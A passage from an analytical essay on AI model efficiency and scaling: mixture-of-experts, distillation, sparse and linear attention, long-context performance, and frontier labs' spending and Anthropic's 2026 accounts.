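Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is its average probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and perfectly even use, the part after α equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. That part equals 4 if one expert gets every token with certainty. If α is too small, the load stays uneven, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task. The Chinese company DeepSeek mainly uses another method, which after each training step slightly raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of busy ones. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), combines this with a weak penalty.

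*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in the best MoE models, researchers have not clearly observed the specialisation that the word "expert" suggests, such as one network handling chemistry and another poetry.

### The cost of 74 billion parameters, 9 billion active

Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter that the token uses. For a model with 74 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active, this comes to 18 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size needs 148 billion, so the MoE model does about an eighth of the arithmetic. (The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text.)

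Mixture-of-experts does not reduce memory use in the same way, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. All 74 billion parameters therefore have to be in memory. At two bytes each they take up 148 GB, nearly twice the capacity of an 80 GB Nvidia H100 chip. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduces this to 37 GB.

Speed often depends more on memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read parameters from its memory) than on arithmetic. Hardware that reads 3,000 GB a second and serves one user would need at least 49 milliseconds per token to read the whole dense model, but only 6 milliseconds to read the MoE model's 18 GB of active parameters. At those rates, the MoE model could write over 160 tokens a second, and the dense one about 20.

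### Mixture of experts against dense models

Whether an MoE model is better than a dense one depends on what the comparison holds equal. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* to measure how much less training computation an MoE model needs to match a dense one. They found that the advantage grew as the share of active experts fell. They then tested their formula for this advantage on two larger models, each trained on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model had 17.5 billion parameters, with 0.85 billion active, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. The MoE model did slightly better with about a seventh of the computation, but it needs nearly three times as much memory to run.

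Li, Rothermel and colleagues held the arithmetic per token fixed and varied the number and size of the experts in more than 2,000 training runs. Adding experts kept improving the models, even when the total expert parameters were 128 times the active ones. As a control, they split an ordinary feed-forward network into pieces and used every piece for each token, which made the model worse. The benefit of MoE therefore seems to come from the extra stored parameters, not from the division into parts. Dense models did better only at the smallest scales, with 10 or 20 million active parameters, which the researchers attributed to these models' short training.

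A stricter comparison gives an MoE model and a dense model the same total number of parameters and the same training computation. Xuyang Li and colleagues did this with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and found that MoE could still perform better, with the best results when about 20% of the parameters were active. Because each token takes less computation to process, the best 2-billion-parameter MoE model could train on 4.6 times as much text with the same computation, but this helps only if that much text is available.

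The researchers also trained MoE models on repeated passes through the dense model's smaller dataset, so that both kinds of model learned from the same data. By the researchers' measure, these MoE models predicted text almost as well as those trained on more data, and still better than the dense models. They did worse on knowledge tests. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four choices per question, the 7-billion-parameter MoE model's score fell from 33% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. Further fine-tuning helped these models a lot, so the result doesn't refute the paper's claim, but I would trust the claim more for reasoning than for factual knowledge.

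Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, account for memory when choosing the number of experts. They trained over 280 models and fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of active parameters, the number of experts and the amount of training text. The table shows the best number of experts under this formula for a given memory and training budget, where 1 means a dense model.

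| Training budget (operations) | 24 GB (one consumer graphics card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With a small training budget, the developer can't train a dense model big enough to fill the memory, so it makes sense to fill it with experts, which take little compute to train. With a large budget and little memory, each stored parameter should contribute as much as possible, and a dense model is the better choice. This fits the market fairly well, since the largest models are MoE models and several of the strong models that fit on one card are dense. However, the bottom rows are a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters.

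All of these experiments are small by current standards. The biggest model Tian and colleagues trained had 28 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight models. The studies also disagree about details. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that an expert that is always active gives no benefit and often does slight harm, yet DeepSeek's V4 models have one in each layer.

### A one-time gain or a growing one?

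The disagreement that matters most for a plateau is about what happens to the advantage at larger scales. Researchers often describe training with a power law,

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation. If MoE lowers only a, it saves the same multiple of computation at every scale. Switching to it produces a jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. If MoE also raises b, the saving grows with the budget.

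Tian and colleagues found that the saving from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews older work suggesting limits, including a 2022 finding that the benefit drops sharply beyond 256 experts. It also says that gains differ widely between tasks. Designs have changed since 2022, and Li, Rothermel and colleagues saw improvement with up to 1,024 experts.

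Even a constant saving is large, since a sevenfold saving equals about five years of cheaper chips at the rate Epoch AI estimates. But a developer can switch from dense to MoE only once, and DeepSeek had done so by 2024. If the saving is constant, most of it is already part of past progress, and further gains have to come from activating a smaller share of the experts or from something else.

### Are models getting smaller?

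Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the sizes of 75 open-weight MoE models. The table includes some of them and two dense models from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
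| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9% |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | dense |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | dense |

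DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) each more than doubled the size of their largest model. Kimi K3 has 4.2 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek V3 and 2.8 times as many active parameters, so it also does more computation per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents size as an achievement, pointing out that the company's models were the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months.

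The largest models have not grown since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and GLM-5.4 is about the same size as GLM-5. Four months is too short to call this a trend. DeepSeek's smaller line did grow over this period. V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters in its main network, almost twice as many as V4-Flash, plus 196 billion in a separate memory.

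The typical new model hasn't shrunk either. Of the MoE models on Raschka's list, 5 of the 20 released before 2026 have at least 500 billion parameters, compared with 19 of the 55 released in 2026. The list isn't a random sample, it includes only open-weight models, and some entries are retrained versions of others. The leading closed labs mostly don't publish model sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the best models are growing.

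Kimi K3 is a good example of labs using efficiency gains to build larger models. Moonshot AI estimates that K3's design and training recipe made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. The company could have used this gain to build a cheaper model of K2's quality, but it built one with nearly three times as many parameters instead.

### Qwen3.8 27B on two versions of the index

The strongest case for small models came in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called Alibaba's model "truly astonishing". With 27 billion parameters, it scored one point below GLM-5.2 and the August edition of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Willison lists at 753 billion and 1.7 trillion.

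That comparison is a little unfair to the large models, because they are MoE and Qwen3.8 27B is dense. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, more than half of the 49 billion that DeepSeek V4-Pro uses and twice as many as V4-Flash. Qwen3.8 27B therefore needs a middling amount of computation per token, though it takes up only around a sixtieth of the storage of V4-Pro.

The August score is from version 4.1.1 of the index. On version 5, the model scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Other models' scores also fell, so the table includes two larger competitors for comparison. The August score for GLM-5.3 is from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

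| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | 20 |

The gap between Qwen and Fable 5.1 grew from 14 points to 30. Most of the increase was between Fable and GLM, where the gap grew from 6 points to 18, while the gap between GLM and Qwen grew only from 8 to 12. Small size can therefore explain only part of why Qwen fell further behind. A large model doesn't always score well either. Mistral Large 4, apparently the trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in October, scored 26.0 in Raschka's November data, only six points more than Qwen.

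DeepSeek's two V4 models offer a cleaner test of size, because the same company trained them on about the same amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash does worse than Pro on knowledge, which the company attributes to its having fewer parameters. On reasoning tasks, Flash gets comparable results if it can think for longer. On agent tasks, which take many steps, it matches Pro on several benchmarks but trails on the hardest ones. So small models are likely to do best on tests that reward reasoning, and to fall behind when an index adds harder tasks and more factual recall, as the Intelligence Index has done.

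Small models aren't always cheap to use, either. Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.53 and takes almost 29 minutes per task on version 5, while Meta's Muse Ember scores 36 for $0.14. At its lowest setting, without reasoning, Qwen scores 10, so half of its score depends on writing a lot before it answers. Output is still the smaller part of the bill. The model produced 128 million tokens over the whole index, which cost $384 at $3 per million. It read 9.87 billion tokens, which would cost $987 even if they all qualified for the cheapest cached price. People who run the model on their own computers avoid these charges but still have to wait for it to answer.

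### How small models improve

Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8 27B have the same number of parameters and the same arrangement of 64 layers, but came out four months apart. Qubrid, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the older one scored 38 on the index, 14 points below its successor's August score. The gain can't have come from the extra parameters of a giant MoE model, so it very probably came from training. Raschka cautions that index scores can't show why two models score differently, since training data, reasoning settings and tool use all affect the result. Some of the 14 points may also reflect training aimed at the kinds of tests in the index.

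The simplest way to improve a small model is to train it for longer. Li, Rothermel and colleagues used about 20 tokens of text per active parameter, the usual rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing power. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,500 per active parameter.

Training a smaller model on more data can reduce total computation, because the smaller model takes less computation to serve. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and serving takes two. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, performs as well as one with 20 billion trained on 40 trillion, and customers will run 100 trillion tokens through either one. In units of 10²⁴ operations, the larger model needs 3 for training and 10 for serving, while the smaller one needs 4.8 for training and 4 for serving. The smaller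 model takes 60% more computation to train but about a third less overall.

Reinforcement learning also works on small models. Raschka's gallery includes a 3-billion-parameter model, built on an older Alibaba coding model, whose gains came mainly from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The third route is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can simply learn from the teacher's written answers. If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities for each next token, the student gets much more information per token. DeepSeek uses a version in which the student writes the text itself and training reduces

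loss = Σ s(v) × ln(s(v) / t(v)),

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to a possible next token v, and the sum runs over all such tokens. If there are only two options and the student gives them 60% and 40% while the teacher gives 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.31. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two agree.

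Distillation can combine specialist models into one, as well as make small models. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then distilled them into a single model. Moonshot did much the same with nine specialists for K3, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model's technical report.

### Why distilled models depend on their teachers

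When a developer distils a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), the teacher limits how much the student can improve. Suppose the student starts at 60 and the teacher at 100, on a scale with no maximum, and each new generation of the student closes half the gap to the teacher. If the teacher improves by 20 points per generation, to 120 and then 140, the student rises to 80, 100 and then 120, gaining 20 points each time. If the teacher stays at 100, the student rises to 80, 90 and then 95, and its gains halve each time.

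Small models are trained using large ones, so they would keep improving for a while after frontier models stopped, just as prices would keep falling. Their progress is therefore poor evidence that frontier models are still improving. A company that gave up on large models to concentrate on efficient small ones would soon need someone else's large model to train them.

A student model doesn't depend entirely on its teacher. On problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning can make the student better than its teacher, because the reward comes from checking the answers. Better data that no teacher wrote may also help a small model. I expect the dependence to be strongest for open-ended work, where a stronger model's example is often the best available substitute for a correct answer.

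### Chips, memory and agents

Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic but requires a lot of memory, so it suits large companies best. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 with 896 experts per layer, 16 of them active for each token, plus 2 that every token uses. Even at four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, more than two eight-chip H100 machines can hold.

An MoE model needs far more simultaneous traffic than a dense model to keep its chips busy, because each expert read from memory is used for only a few of the tokens. If 100 tokens from different users go through one of K3's layers together, and the router spreads them evenly and independently, the chance that none of them is routed to a given expert is (1 − 16/896)^100, or about 16%. The hardware therefore has to read about 84% of the experts, and it uses each one for only about two tokens on average. In a dense model, it uses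 every parameter it reads for all 100. A company with few customers or few chips may therefore be better off with a smaller model.

When a model serves a single user, no other requests share the work of reading its parameters, so a sparse model that fits in memory can work very well. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) ran a 125-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop computer, using a 72.5 GB compressed file. Only 6 billion of the parameters are active, which makes the model significantly faster.

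Where memory is the tighter limit, some developers have started looping, which reuses parameters instead of adding more. GLM-5.4, released in late November, sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice, so it does as much computation as a model with 106 layers. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times, so it uses 3.4 billion different parameters per token but does as much arithmetic as a model that uses 5.4 billion. MoE improves a model by storing more parameters than it uses for each token, while looping tries to improve it by using stored parameters more than once. These models are too new to tell how much looping helps.

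Agents add to the pressure for efficiency because they read much more than they write. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.8 27B read 77 tokens for each one it produced. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash suits this pattern because it uses 8 billion active parameters when reading and 16 billion when writing. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work, and that success there will attract more investment in efficient models for particular fields.

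## Experiments with cheaper attention and long context

Long inputs require a lot of computation mainly because of attention, the step in each layer that brings in information from other tokens. Since 2025, several developers have greatly reduced the computation attention needs, with little loss of quality in their own tests. They have used much of the saving to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Agents need long windows for jobs that last hours, but models still make more mistakes as the text gets longer, often well before the window is full.

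### How attention works

To make sense of "The council returned the budget to the mayor because it contained errors", a model has to connect "it" with "budget". An attention layer computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information from elsewhere would be useful to the token, the key describes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is that information.

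The layer compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / (e^(q·k₁/√d) + … + e^(q·kₙ/√d)).

Here n is the number of tokens so far and d is the length of the lists. The output is the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. For three tokens with exponents 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A layer does this many times in parallel with different lists, and each computation is called a head.

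A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per attention head. A million-token text is 100 times as long as a 10,000-token text but needs 10,000 times as many comparisons, 500 billion instead of 50 million.

### A 246 GB cache

The other cost is memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model writes, so the software stores them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them. For a model with 60 layers, 8 key–value heads, 128 dimensions and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

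60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes,

where one of the 2s is for storing both a key and a value. That is about 0.25 MB per token, or 246 GB for a million tokens, more than three H100 chips can hold.

With full attention, the hardware must read this whole cache for every token the model writes. At 3,000 GB a second, that takes 82 milliseconds. Serving many users at once doesn't help much, because each conversation has its own cache, even though they all share the model's parameters. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that one test machine could serve six requests of 128,000 tokens at the same time, but only two of 195,000.

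### Storing less per token

The 8 key–value heads in the example already reduce storage, since models often have many more query heads that share them. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces it further by storing one compressed list of numbers per layer for each token. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.ai's model, this list has 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 for 8 ordinary heads. In Z.ai's tests, the compression at first lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 38.5 to 33.5. A change to the training method then raised it to 36.7.

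DeepSeek has since merged the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and stored them in fewer bits. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache for a million tokens at about 2% of what a common design needs. That design has the same heads, dimensions and bytes as the example above, so 246 GB would become about 5 GB. V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB per million tokens, which is 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

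V4.1-Flash does better than V4-Flash on benchmarks, but it is also much larger and was trained on about 40% more text. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the compression itself reduces quality.

### Sparse attention

Most of the weights in a long text are close to zero, so a model could skip most of the comparisons if it knew in advance which ones mattered. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a small extra network, the indexer, to guess. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives its score for an earlier token s as

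score(s) = w₁ × max(0, q₁·kₛ) + … + w_h × max(0, q_h·kₛ),

where h is the number of indexer heads, kₛ is the indexer's key for token s, and the queries q and weights w come from the current token. The layer then runs ordinary attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a text of 128K tokens (131,072), that is one token in 64.

DeepSeek added this sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, to reproduce the weights of full attention, then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. Later training was the same for the sparse model and the original. Their benchmark scores and Arena ratings were similar, and the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, the long-document test that Artificial Analysis later dropped from its index. But the sparse model's extra training may have made up for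 a loss caused by sparse attention.

Z.ai's evidence is somewhat better on this point, because it needed only 20 billion tokens to adapt GLM-5 to sparse attention. After fine-tuning on the same data, the sparse and full-attention versions had the same training loss. At a context length of 128K tokens, the sparse version scored six points higher on one question-answering test and three points lower on another.

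In a smaller experiment, Z.ai tested GLM-4.7-Flash on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. At 128K tokens, the model scored 79.2 with full attention, 71.4 after Z.ai had trained only the indexer, and 78.9 after it had trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens. *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction" because every earlier token remains available for selection. The drop to 71.4 suggests that this claim is too strong. Skipping tokens loses information, though the model can learn to compensate for nearly all of the loss.

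The reduction in attention computation is also smaller than the ratio of 1 to 64 suggests. Z.ai puts it at 1.5 to 2 times for long texts. This is probably because the indexer still scores every earlier token, so its own computation grows with the square of the length, as *IndexCache* (2026) points out. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that, at long context, the indexer, which was meant to speed up attention, now takes most of the time. The cache doesn't shrink either, because the next token may need any of the earlier ones.

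V4.1-Flash reduces the indexer's work. When the model writes a token, one layer in its second half scans the whole text and shortlists 16,384 positions, and later layers choose 512 from that list. With this and the other changes, going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation per written token by only a quarter.

### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. Each new token adds its value to the table under its key, and a query reads out a mixture of what is there. In the simplest version, if a text gives one key the value 1 and later corrects it to 4, the table returns 5. Newer versions correct the old entry instead:

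new entry = (1 − β) × old entry + β × value.

With β at 1, the 4 replaces the 1. With β at 0.5, the entry becomes 2.5. The model computes β for each token.

If keys have 128 dimensions, one head's fixed table can store at most 128 values without interference, and a million-token text contains far more. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers so that the model can still look up individual tokens.

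Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. Each full-attention layer stores a compressed 1.125 KB per token, so the 24 layers together store 27 KB per token.

| Design for K3's 93 layers | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Full attention everywhere, uncompressed | about 4,500 GB |
| Full attention everywhere, compressed | about 105 GB |
| 24 full layers, compressed, and 69 linear layers | about 27 GB |

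The linear layers add 54 MB of memory on each of eight chips, regardless of text length. Compression saves far more memory than the hybrid design does, but the hybrid design cuts the memory left after compression by 74%.

K3 is a scaled-up version of an experimental hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the hybrid with a full-attention model. Both were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. In that comparison, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, against 47.2 for full attention, and 84.3 on RULER at 128K tokens, against 81.3. At a million tokens of context, it generated each token 6.3 times as fast as the full-attention model.

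The researchers also varied the share of linear layers in a smaller model, with the same computing budget each time. Lower perplexity is better.

| Linear layers per full layer | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Using one or three linear layers per full layer gives nearly the same results, so the main reason to use three is that it takes less compute. These small models were trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the table also gives little evidence about how many full layers a model needs to find a fact in a text of a million tokens.

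Z.ai got much worse results from linear attention. It replaced full attention in half the layers of an existing 9-billion-parameter model with either sliding windows, which limit a layer to the most recent tokens, or one of two kinds of linear attention. It then trained each version on 190 billion more tokens. RepoQA tests whether a model can find the right piece of code in a large project.

| Replacement in half the layers | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | RepoQA, 128K |
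|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 85.4 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Sliding window, every other layer | 65.9 | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window, layers chosen by search | 83.7 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Linear (Gated DeltaNet) | 76.8 | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Linear, reusing more of the old weights | 81.8 | 67.0 | 58.5 |

These results conflict less with Moonshot's than they seem to, because Z.ai converted a finished model, whereas Moonshot trained its hybrid from the start. Z.ai also trained the replacements on texts of up to 64K tokens, while the original model had been tuned for 128K, so the comparison at 128K slightly favors the original. The results suggest that linear layers work well if the model learns with them from the beginning, and that sparse attention is the safer way to reduce the computation an existing model needs.

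Moonshot's result has some outside support. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports another developer's tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which Moonshot's version of linear attention beat Gated DeltaNet by about 5 points on MMLU-Pro. Both methods are linear, so this doesn't confirm that a hybrid beats full attention. The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid in its M1 model but returned to full attention in M2, according to Lynskey in *Beyond Standard LLMs*.

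Kimi K3.1 Pro combines the two approaches. As Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers and uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24.

### A million tokens in, fewer used well

A model can't necessarily use all the text that fits in its advertised context window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about collections of documents. Their accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points as the context grew from 32K to 200K tokens. GLM 4.6 scored 38% at 200K, while a model with only 3 billion parameters scored 43% at 32K.

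Newer models also score lower on longer texts. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 8K to a million tokens. Up to 128K, most lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some continued to decline gradually and others dropped sharply. Models that reason before answering did better at every length. In October, *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16K tokens, less than a fiftieth of V4-Pro's context window. Both were worst at using evidence from the middle of a text.

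Part of such a decline may come from the task rather than the model's attention. Finding a total across all the documents takes more work when the collection is longer, and a person would make more mistakes too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that length hurt performance most on this kind of question. Tests that hide the same fact in more and more irrelevant text isolate the effect of length better, but they resemble real work less.

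Longer texts also hurt performance more when the task is harder. If a model has a 98% chance of finding each relevant fact, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of finding all 20 facts. If a longer text lowers the chance for each fact to 95%, the chance of finding all 20 falls to 36%. A test that requires one fact would show a drop of three points, while a test that requires all 20 would show a drop of 31. This may be why *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several frontier models did well at 128K tokens and above until the tasks got harder, and then all of them did badly.

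A model's usable context length therefore depends on the kind of task and the tolerance for mistakes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that the evidence for K3 at a million tokens consists of benchmark scores, which don't show whether the new attention design produced them. This is a fair objection to crediting the design, although scores are what a buyer needs.

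Most of these tests predate the leading models of autumn 2026, which probably score higher. In *CorpusQA* (2026), the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 80 at 128K tokens to 51 at a million, which was still by far the best result at that length.

### Why agents need long context

An agent adds to its context at every step, as it opens files, runs programs and reads the results. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, a 128K window is full after about 50 steps and a million-token window after 400. Once the window is full, the agent has to drop some of its context, possibly including the error message or instruction it needs next.

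Context limits can have a large effect on benchmark scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a 128K-token context window, and more than 20% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, needed more than that. Software that manages what stays in the context raised the score from 51.4 to 67.6 without any change to the model.

Good software can therefore partly replace a longer context window, as it did for OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. But the software may remove or summarise details that matter later. *AgentLongBench* (2026) gave models long puzzles in which every earlier clue counts, and at most lengths the plain model with its full history beat versions with an external memory.

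Agents also need to use the text they keep. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking did about equally well on agent tasks with 8K tokens of description, and most models scored above 70%. Accuracy fell quickly for all models as the descriptions grew, but the frontier models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones in the longer settings. A benchmark of short tasks would not have shown most of that difference.

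More efficient attention also helps with reasoning, because the reasoning a model writes out takes up context. DeepSeek trained a variant of V3.2, called Speciale, with a weaker penalty on long answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Speciale wrote 35,000 tokens per question and scored 30.6, compared with 21,000 tokens and 25.1 for V3.2. Its training data also differed, so length may not explain the whole gain.

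### Where the savings went

Speciale is also evidence for the view that efficiency has replaced capability as the goal. DeepSeek had a method that gave better answers, but it limited the length of answers in the standard V3.2 to reduce cost and delay. In its report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek presents lower deployment costs as a central aim and says the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. This is a claim that the model is good enough, and it depends heavily on which tasks are counted. DeepSeek acknowledges in the same report that larger models are still ahead on scientific agent tasks.

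The companies, however, used most of the savings to offer longer context windows. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache that V3.2 would need. Because a cache grows in proportion to the text, V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is about as big as V3.2's for 100,000. DeepSeek was therefore able to offer a window nearly eight times as long as the previous 128K, with slightly less memory for a full window than before. Keeping the 128K window would have cut that memory by about 90%. Customers with short texts still get the saving as a lower cost.

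Z.ai made a similar choice with GLM-5. It says sparse attention let it make the model about twice as large as GLM-4.5 and train it on more text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the computation that attention requires as an obstacle to longer reasoning and tasks, so reducing it is a way to raise capability as well as save money.

This evidence comes almost entirely from Chinese developers of open-weight models, who publish their designs. They have fewer chips than the leading American labs, so they have more reason to save compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't disclose how their models' attention works, so the experiments can't show how those companies divide their effort between cutting costs and improving capability.

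## Observed spending, releases and use of AI

Spending and releases give some idea of the leading American labs' priorities. If the labs had moved from capability to deployment, they should be shifting computing power from research and training to inference for customers, and releasing fewer frontier models and more cheap ones. In both cases the amounts matter more than the shares. A lab that quadruples its computing power can halve the share it uses for research and still double the amount.

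### Capital spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion, as much as 80% more than in 2025, when the four companies spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

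The capital spending plans are good evidence that large companies expect demand for computing to grow quickly, but we can infer little from them about what the computing is for. A company that expected no further improvement in models would still build data centres if it expected many more people to use the models it already had. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading labs together used less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%.

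### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing are more useful, because they cover a single frontier lab. The table combines figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The first-quarter revenue and the first two compute figures are calculated from the growth rates and percentages in these sources.

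| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter for two main reasons. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

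A lab's spending lags behind its plans. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of its 2026 bill comes from decisions it made in 2025. If the company had concluded last summer that stronger models weren't worth building, its compute costs could keep rising well into 2027.

New commitments reflect more recent expectations. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about half of this falls due by the end of 2030, including about $70 billion in the year from October 2026, nearly twice the third quarter's annual rate. About $214 billion depends on conditions such as partners finding the money to build. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect to need less computing power, but it would sign similar contracts even if it expected only more customers.

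The accounts also show some price competition. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, quarterly revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion. Customers gained from falling prices, but growth in use added about ten times as much revenue as the cuts and discounts removed. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens that customers consume, so the growth can't come mainly from subscribers who pay and hardly use the product.

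Token volumes would be better evidence. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, point out that Anthropic doesn't publish them or say how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

### Research or customers?

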